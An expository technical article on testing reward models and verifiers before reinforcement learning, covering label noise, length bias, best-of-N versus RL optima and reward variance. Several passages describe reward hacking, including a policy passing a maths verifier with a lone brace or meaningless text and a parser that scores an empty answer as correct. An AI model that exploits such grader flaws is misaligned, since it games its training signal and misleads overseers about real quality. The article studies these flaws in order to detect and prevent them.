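# Testing reward models and verifiers before reinforcement learning: label noise, distributional bias and gameability

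## What does it mean to test a reward without training a policy on it?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model before this stage begins is the initial policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two such stages. In preference tuning, the reward represents human taste. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether each answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code.

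No instrument measures helpfulness or sound reasoning directly, so developers train on a proxy reward instead of the true reward, which is the quality they actually want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given prompt and answer, and traces it in human feedback, feedback from AI judges and program checks. Reward hacking is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Developers would rather learn about the gap before they pay for training, so they usually check the reward first on answers that already exist.

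### Reward models and verifiers

A reward model is a learned model that gives an answer a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a language model with an extra output layer to predict the choice. The standard assumption behind such training is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

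P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point. In a statistical survey of the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that the comparisons determine only score differences. Adding five points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to another score.

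Some reward models grade the working as well as the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a whole maths solution is correct, with a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. They multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution, so a ten-step solution with 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60. Grading each step is appealing partly because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer cannot detect.

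A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the final answer, standardize its format and compare it with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for example by running a program on a test suite. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer against a reference. All three types sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). For example, an answer checker that matches text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

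### One step of training

Group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows most plainly how training uses these scores. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, say eight, and the reward scores each one. The trainer then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

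Suppose a verifier accepts two of the eight answers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one has about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Training therefore needs some reward variance, meaning a spread of scores over the answers the policy is likely to produce.

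Many recipes also use a penalty based on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution over answers has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from the reward, where π is the policy, π₀ is the initial policy, and β is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. An answer that has become much more likely than it was at the start therefore needs a higher score to offset the penalty. Some recent reasoning recipes drop the penalty; *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

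This arithmetic does not depend on whether an accepted answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. In a small simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance and the share of hacks kept rising while correctness eventually fell, a decline that the reward alone would not have shown.

### Why people test without training

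The obvious way to test a reward is to train a policy on it and evaluate the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but also "prohibitively expensive". Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a model of 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Comparing twenty candidate rewards this way would take twenty such training runs.

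People usually avoid training a policy because of the cost, but a training run is also an unreliable test of a reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) made this case for reinforcement learning in general, before the practice reached chatbots. A good reward looks bad if the optimiser fails, and a bad reward can look good if the test doesn't expose its error. Suppose the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and passes, and the error shows up only in a setting where A is out of reach. The paper instead compares the learned reward directly with a reference reward over a chosen set of situations. Gleave and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative method for evaluating a reward without training a policy.

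Language-model training has the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report that results from one early configuration of their trainer varied with the random seed, and that an off-the-shelf library saved unchanged models without warning. Results vary even when training works properly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran each of eight coding recipes ten times and recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. For the same recipe, the median from five runs differed from the median from the other five by 24% on average. A test on stored answers gives nearly the same result every time, takes only hours, and cannot fail because of a bad learning rate.

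### The two usual tests

Best-of-N reranking, the older method, samples N answers from a fixed model, keeps the one that the reward scores highest, and has a more trusted judge grade it. Stiennon and colleagues used it to study the effects of optimising a metric. They sampled from a supervised model, with N up to 2,048, and compared their reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human judges found that quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under the reward models. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare rewards on different scales. The distance from the original model can also be calculated directly as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 6.6 nats for the best of 2,048.

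Stiennon and colleagues used reranking as a side experiment that took little compute compared with training a policy. Lightman and colleagues based their whole evaluation on it. They kept one generator fixed, sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style maths problems, and measured how often the solution the reward model ranked highest had the right final answer. The process reward model reached 78.2% and beat the outcome reward model at every number of samples tested. They wrote that training the generator by reinforcement learning was "intentionally not the focus of this work". That was a reasonable limit for a paper about reward models, and they did not claim that the ranking of the two models would hold after training. Reranking has since become a common way to evaluate reward models, including those intended for training, although a good reranking result may not carry over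 to training.

The design has changed little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 prompts and N up to 405, in which a separate "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. Of the three reward models compared, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold model scored those picks lowest. Reranking can therefore expose an inflated reward, provided the gold model does not share the flaw.

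A verification test checks whether each verdict is correct, so the tester needs answers or steps whose correct verdict is already known. People can supply the labels, as they did for the 800,000 solution steps in PRM800K, a dataset released by Lightman and colleagues. For answer checkers, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) instead starts from a known correct answer and rewrites it by a rule that preserves its mathematical meaning, so any rejection is an error. It also counts crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on a wrong answer has not judged it.

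### Three flaws in one small grader

For example, a grader might score replies to 1,000 short arithmetic questions. It finds the final answer in each reply, compares it with an answer key, and gives one point for a match. The builder also wants readable working, so a small reward model adds up to 0.2 points for clarity.

Thirty of the keys are wrong. For 17 × 6, the key has 112 instead of 102. This is label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data or verdicts behind a reward. If the policy answers 102 eight times, the grader rejects all eight and, leaving the bonus aside, the policy learns nothing from the question. If one of the eight replies is 112 instead, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct ones get −0.38 each, so the update pushes the policy towards the mistake. But the thirty errors have nothing in common, so the policy could exploit them only by memorising them. Patterned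 noise is worse because the policy can learn the pattern, for example by rounding down if the person who wrote the keys always did. Wrong labels are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

The clarity bonus has a different fault. It rises with length, because the clearer answer in the data behind it was usually the longer one. This is distributional bias, a systematic preference for a feature other than quality. The bonus is only 0.2 and correctness earns a full point, so a long wrong answer never beats a short right one. But when the policy always gets a question right, all eight replies earn the point and only the bonus separates them. If four replies get 0.05 and four get 0.15, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into advantages of −1 and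 +1, the same as four wrong and four right answers would get. The policy therefore learns to write longer answers to easy questions. Stiennon and colleagues found this kind of bias in their own reward model. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

A grader also has distributional bias if its accuracy depends on the source of the answers. If it parses decimals well and fractions badly, its error rate is low for a model that writes decimals and high for one that writes fractions, so neither rate is a property of the grader alone.

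The last fault is in the parser. When a reply is a single opening brace, the parser finds no answer and returns an empty string, which the comparison routine counts as a match. No ordinary reply looks like that, so the grader could mark ten thousand ordinary replies without revealing the fault. A policy that finds this reply can get a full point on all 1,000 questions. The fault makes the reward gameable, meaning that it gives high scores to some low-quality answers that a policy could learn to produce. In a real training run reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the policy learned to pass a model-based maths verifier with a lone "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text.

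Both halves of that definition matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that accepts any answer within 1 of the correct one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. This false positive is perfectly repeatable, but a policy has little to gain from it, since one that can get that close has more or less solved the problem.

The categories overlap in borderline cases. If the length bonus were 2 points instead of 0.2, padding would raise the score more than being correct would, and the bias would then be an exploit.

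### Four levels of access

People use "without a policy" for tests that have quite different requirements. The strictest kind needs only the reward's code or weights and the ability to run it on any text. The tester makes the probes, by hand or with a program, so an input like the lone brace gets tested only if someone thinks to try it. Arunkumar and colleagues audited their verifiers this way, with a program that generated explanations of access-control decisions, ranging from faithful to padded to plainly wrong. Their main measure was selection error, the probability that a reward scores the truly worse of two answers higher.

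More often the tester uses a fixed pool of labeled answers written by other models. Frick and colleagues published a pool of 2,555 prompts with 32 answers to each, drawn from four models, and checked every answer for correctness. Testers can run a new reward on the same pool and compare the result with earlier ones. The weakness is coverage, the extent to which the test answers include those that a trained policy would give. Four models from 2024 may never write the kind of answer that matters for the policy the tester plans to train.

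Samples from the initial policy improve on this, because training starts from these answers. They show which errors the policy already triggers and how often, and whether the reward varies within a group. But they are not enough to predict what happens during training. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could take longer to become dominant in a policy that hacked more often before training than in one that hardly hacked at all.

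Tests that use purpose-made probes, fixed pools or initial samples are off-policy, because no policy trained on the reward wrote the answers. A short pilot run does train a policy on the reward, but only for a few dozen steps or with a smaller model. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast runs of a model with 4 billion, and they count this as prediction before training because the target run has not started. Arunkumar and colleagues added a short pilot to their audit for the narrower purpose of measuring how often the reward gives every answer in a group the same score. One of their verifiers checked only whether an explanation stated the right decision, and in the full run 137 of 150 training steps gave no training signal. Nobody could have worked out that number from the verifier's code alone, because it also depends on how easily the policy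 gets the decision right.

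## Why can a flaw stay hidden in best-of-N and take over in reinforcement learning?

Best-of-N reranking and reinforcement learning both make high-scoring answers more common, but reranking can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold. With N = 16, an error that the initial policy makes once in ten thousand answers stays rare, appearing at most 16 times in ten thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit and can make that error the policy's usual answer.

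### How far each method can move an answer

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie, and let F(r) be the share of the initial policy's answers that score below r. An answer with score r wins if it comes up in one of the N draws and the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(r)^(N−1). Reranking therefore changes the answer's probability to

π_N(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × N × F(r)^(N−1)

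With N = 16, best-of-N makes an answer at the 50th percentile of scores about 2,000 times rarer, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times more common, and the top answer 16 times more common, which is the largest increase possible. This limit holds even when scores tie, because best-of-N can only pick an answer it has drawn, and the probability that a given answer appears among N draws is at most N times its original probability.

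The KL divergence between the reranked and original distributions is also small, about 1.8 nats for the best of 16. This figure comes from the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) showed that the formula is exact when the scores are continuous and each answer has its own score.

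Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different target. It maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the distribution that does this best is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point more than another, the optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05 that is about 485 million. The size of the lead matters here, whereas reranking uses only the order of the scores. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point to this exponential as the reason why one over-scored reasoning step can distort a policy so badly.

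### A one-in-ten-thousand exploit

Take an exploit that the initial policy produces once in 10,000 answers and that scores one point above everything else. For simplicity, let all the other answers have the same score. (If some of them score lower, the exploit's share at the optimum is larger still.)

| Selection method | Share of outputs that are the exploit |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.01% |
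| Best of 16 | 0.16% |
| Best of 512 | 5.0% |
| Best of 30,000 | 95% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.2 | 1.5% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.1 | 69% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.05 | 99.998% |

A tester who runs best-of-16 on 500 questions draws 8,000 answers, and there is a 45% chance that none of them uses the exploit. If the exploit does appear, it probably makes only one of the 500 selected answers wrong, which nobody would notice in an accuracy figure. The tester would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing the exploit at least once.

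The KL penalty doesn't stop the exploit from taking over at β = 0.05. Moving all the probability onto an answer that started at one in ten thousand adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.46 points, but it raises the reward by one point. The penalty and the gain are equal at β ≈ 0.11. The exploit's share rises sharply around that value, from 1.5% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.1.

These figures describe the optimum, which a real run may never reach, partly because training cannot reinforce an answer that it never samples. A run with 128 questions per step and eight answers to each draws 1,024 answers per step. At the initial rate, the exploit appears about once in ten steps and has a 99.4% chance of appearing within the first 50. Group relative policy optimisation then gives it an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven answers tie. This is the largest advantage possible in a group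 of eight, and it is the same whether the exploit leads by one point or by a hundred, so a single update doesn't raise the exploit's probability in proportion to exp(r/β). But each update makes the exploit a little more likely, so it tends to be sampled again sooner. Reranking has no such feedback, because every draw comes from the unchanged initial policy.

A training run may never sample a much rarer exploit, even if the optimal policy would use it almost every time. At one in ten million, the optimum for β = 0.05 still gives the exploit 98% of the probability. But a 500-step run of this size draws only 512,000 answers, so it has about a 5% chance of ever sampling the exploit, unless training on other answers makes it more common. A tester therefore needs to worry most about exploits that are too rare to show up in a reranking test but common enough to show up in a training run. For the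 sizes used here, that range is roughly one in a thousand to one in a million. Deliberate searches, covered in a later section, can find such answers more effectively than random sampling.

### Rewards that only accept or reject

The example assumed that the exploit scores higher than a good answer. Many verifiers instead give every accepted answer one point, so the exploit only ties with correct answers. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that with such a reward, the RL optimum approaches the initial policy restricted to accepted answers as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Accepted answers keep their original proportions, so in this case the multiplier is capped at one divided by the initial policy's acceptance rate.

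The cap protects easy questions but not hard ones. If the policy answers a question correctly 25% of the time, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 tries makes up 0.04% of the accepted answers and keeps that share in the optimum. If the policy answers correctly only once in 100,000 tries, the same exploit makes up 91%. This optimum is calculated separately for each question, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them, so an exploit it learns on hard questions may spread to easy ones. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of accepted answers is optimal, including one made up entirely of the exploit.

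Reranking with an accept-or-reject verifier has a simple accuracy formula, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives for a system that submits a random accepted answer and counts as failing if it accepts none. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An answer is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a correct answer is then

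S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, approaches one as N grows. This leaves a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the verifier makes only false negatives, f is zero and a/s is 1, so its errors only slow the approach to the ceiling. False positives lower the ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues prove the same asymmetry and apply it to process reward models. One model they list, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of the correct steps in a benchmark but only 31% of the wrong ones. If half the candidate steps are correct, a verifier with those rates has a ceiling of 58%.

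When N is small, best-of-N hides the limit that false positives place on its success rate. Suppose each sample answers a hard question correctly with probability p = 0.01, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Best-of-4 succeeds 3.3% of the time, against 3.6% for a verifier with no false positives. At N = 256, the success rates are 15% and 90%. Iyengar's general rule is that false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the false-positive rate, so with few samples a verifier performs almost as well as one without false positives.

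In theory, the same ceiling applies to training. Large-N reranking and the small-penalty RL optimum both approach the initial policy restricted to accepted answers, so on each question both are correct with probability a/s. This is the best argument for using reranking to forecast training, but it holds only if N is large and error rates stay fixed. Iyengar confirmed on three coding benchmarks that a verifier's false-positive rate tends to be higher for more capable models. A ceiling measured on the initial policy may therefore be wrong for the trained policy.

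### Measured curves for the two methods

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-series policies against each proxy, by reranking or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted well:

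Best-of-N: gold score = d(A − B·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B·log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

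Individual cases vary more than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, it gave the highest score to an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored well below the sponge.

Best-of-N is harsher than reinforcement learning per nat of KL divergence, although people sometimes take these results to mean that it is gentler. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to ruin it. The pattern is similar for the one-in-ten-thousand exploit. The RL optimum at β = 0.05 lies 9.2 nats from the initial policy. By the usual formula, best-of-N reaches that distance at N ≈ 27,000, where it would pick the exploit on 93% of prompts.

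In practice, reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-N does. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the initial policy in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. In best-of-N it grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching 30 nats would take about 30 trillion samples per prompt. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

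*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) identifies conditions under which best-of-N and reinforcement learning agree. At equal KL divergence, they give identical distributions if the scores follow one particular exponential shape below a maximum. They also converge, per token, for very long answers whose reward is a sum of small local rewards, but N must then grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer needs N ≈ 22,000. An exploit like the lone brace doesn't fit the second condition either, because its score comes from the whole answer rather than building up token by token. So the theory supports best-of-N as a stand-in for reinforcement learning only at values of N that nobody uses in a routine test.

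### What a small N measures

Most learned rewards give graded scores, so their behaviour under reranking depends on more than one pair of error rates. Dorner and colleagues describe it with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Turn the score into an accept-or-reject rule by choosing a threshold, and lower the threshold from the top. The curve T(x) gives the share of right answers above the threshold at the point where a share x of the wrong answers is above it. For a single question that the policy answers correctly with probability p, they prove that

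accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(x)^(N−1) dx

where ψ(x) = (1 − p)(1 − x) + p(1 − T(x)) is the share of all answers below the threshold. The subtracted term is the chance that a wrong answer wins: one of the N draws is wrong, and the rest all score below it.

At N = 2 the integral depends only on the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. As N grows, ψ^(N−1) shrinks towards zero everywhere except near x = 0, so only the highest-scoring answers still count. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy tends to

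T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p)

For example, suppose p is 0.3 and two rewards have curves that each consist of two straight lines. Reward A puts 55% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones above its threshold, while reward B puts 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones above its threshold. Both have an area under the curve of 0.75, and both select a right answer 40.5% of the time at best-of-2. At best-of-16, the rate is 81% for A and 47.5% for B. Further sampling raises A's rate to at most 82.5% and leaves B's unchanged.

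If reward A also has the one-in-ten-thousand exploit, its curve starts with a tiny flat stretch, because the exploit outranks every right answer. Accuracy at best-of-16 drops by only about 0.1 points, but the limit drops from 82.5% to zero.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of small-N data can predict a reward's accuracy at large N. For any reward whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any largest tested N, there are two other rewards whose accuracy matches it as closely as desired up to that N. As N increases further, the accuracy of one falls to zero and that of the other climbs to 100%. Their experiments show a milder divergence. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, language-model judges gave almost the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole test set, a judge with 4 billion parameters matched one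 with 32 billion at low N and fell behind at higher N.

### Raising N until quality turns down

Increasing N until true quality starts to fall exposes some hidden flaws, and recent results show that such flaws are common. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a model with 3 billion parameters and used an open reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other reward models, so a test that stopped at the peak would have missed the flaw in all three.

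Unusual answers seem to have caused much of the damage. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. Subtracting that error from the score kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% at N = 512. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if the reward's ROC curve is not concave, so on at least some questions the share of right answers must rise somewhere as the score falls.

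How large N must be depends on the highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat reranking as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, and right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The wrong side catches up at around

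N* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Suppose right answers lead by one point on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, N* is about 7. If it is 1.2, N* is about 270,000. The formula gives only a rough scale and not the exact peak, but a gap that wide matters. The two rewards look almost equally good on pairs, preferring the right answer 71% and 74% of the time. Best-of-512 would expose the first and pass the second.

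True quality can change direction more than once as N grows, so a tester can't safely stop at the first clear fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, and uses it in a method that finds the best N from a set of proxy and true scores. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose answers are good only if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then picks a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 60% at N = 3, 1% at N = 50 and 95% at N = 30,000. Quality is guaranteed to change direction at most once as N grows if it changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A reward with separate flaws at different score levels may not meet that condition.

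The test also takes a lot of compute. Running best-of-512 on 1,000 prompts requires 512,000 answers, as many as the 500-step training run in the earlier example, though without the model updates. Gao and colleagues showed that one pool of answers can be reused to estimate results for every smaller N. Trusted grading often takes more resources than generating the answers. An answer key takes almost no effort to apply, but where quality is a matter of human taste, someone has to grade the answers that the reward picks.

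It takes less work to measure the verifier's error rates in a small labelled pilot and use them to calculate accuracy at larger N. Iyengar fits the accept-or-reject formula to a pilot, typically of 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, and allows the error rates to vary between tasks. On a benchmark of software-repair agents, this method was clearly better at forecasting accuracy at much larger N than extending a power-law curve. On code with real tests, it was modestly better. It had no advantage when the system picked the answer with the highest score, which is how people usually rerank with a reward model. Like any small sample, a pilot also contains no direct evidence about errors too rare to appear in it.

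Best-of-N can miss a flaw even when N is very large, because it always samples from the initial policy, while each reinforcement learning step samples from the policy that the previous step produced. For example, an exploit might combine three independent habits, each of which appears in one answer in 1,000 and adds a third of a point to the reward on its own. All three appear together in one answer in a billion, so a best-of-N test would need about three billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing the combination. A training run that samples 1,024 answers per step would contain each habit about once per step, and it can reinforce the three separately until the combination becomes common.

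## Does a reward model that ranks answers well also train a policy well?

Good ranking is enough for best-of-N reranking, but not for training a policy. Reranking uses only the order of the scores, while policy-gradient methods also use the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question. Reward A scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and reward B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 40. Best-of-4 picks the fourth answer under both. Group relative policy optimisation gives the answers advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 under A, but −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and +1.73 under B. Training therefore makes the second-best answer more likely under A and less likely under B.

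### Accuracy and reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how two properties of a reward model affect training. One is accuracy, which most benchmarks report. It is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward, and it depends on which model wrote the answers. Off-policy accuracy uses answers from other models, and on-policy accuracy uses answers from the policy itself.

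The other property is reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's likely answers. For a prompt x it is

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy and r̄(x) is the average score. If ten equally likely answers score 0.501, 0.502 and so on up to 0.510, in exactly the right order, accuracy is 100% but the variance is only about 0.000008.

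Variance matters because of the form of the gradient. To raise the average reward, a policy-gradient method follows the average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) × ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's answers. If every likely answer scores close to the average, every term is close to zero and the policy barely moves. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a given amount is at least

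t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts, using the initial policy. The constant C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. It guarantees that training is slow when variance is low, but training can still be slow when variance is high. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real runs use estimated gradients and finite steps.

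Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. They point out that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, which rescaling also amplifies. Group relative policy optimisation magnifies small score differences, as the clarity bonus in the arithmetic grader showed. This helps if the differences reflect real quality but does harm if they are mostly error.

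### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The first ranks every answer correctly but keeps all scores between 0 and 1/T. The minimum training time grows in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large.

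The fast reward gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in reverse order of quality. If there are 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training still moves towards the good answer, because it is the only one with a high score. The time this takes is at most proportional to one divided by that answer's initial probability. The proof assumes a small KL penalty and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

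When the same two rewards are used for reranking, their order reverses and the squeezed reward does better. If the policy writes the good answer 1% of the time, best-of-16 with the "fast" reward selects it on 15% of attempts and picks the worst of the 16 samples on the other 85%. The squeezed reward picks the best of the 16 every time. For any policy and any N, no reward can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N, because a perfectly accurate reward always selects the truly best answer in the sample.

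Razin and colleagues' general theorem is that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They don't conclude that accurate reward models train policies badly, and they expect accurate ones to be harder to hack, which matters more the longer training runs.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the best reward for one policy can be a poor one for another. The proof uses two rewards, each of which gives +1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never writes the second learns quickly from the first reward and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never the first. A leaderboard that gives each reward model one score for all policies can't show how its usefulness varies between them.

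### Testing the theory on small models

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on several rewards. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled all the preference data. They trained five reward models on mixtures of answer pairs sampled from the initial policy and pairs written by other models, taken from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a "flattened" version of the true reward by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged.

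| Reward | Off-policy accuracy | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.758 | 0.640 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.762 | 0.587 | 0.314 |
| Flattened true reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.256 |

Of the five trained models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy has the lowest on-policy accuracy, and vice versa. Anyone who chose a reward model by testing it on UltraFeedback answers would therefore have picked the one that was worst at judging this policy's answers.

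Before training, the researchers rescaled each reward so that its scores over 5,000 sampled answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, had a standard deviation of 1. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the reward's total variance is between answers to the same prompt. The other 37% is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from that part because it chooses only the answers. By this measure, only about a quarter of the true reward's variance was useful for training.

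The flattened reward raised the true score much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given true score with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

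This experiment used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the other scores for the same prompt but does not divide by their spread. Group relative policy optimisation does divide by the spread, so it would undo most of the flattening. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy alone isn't enough, but how much the flattening hurts training depends on the algorithm.

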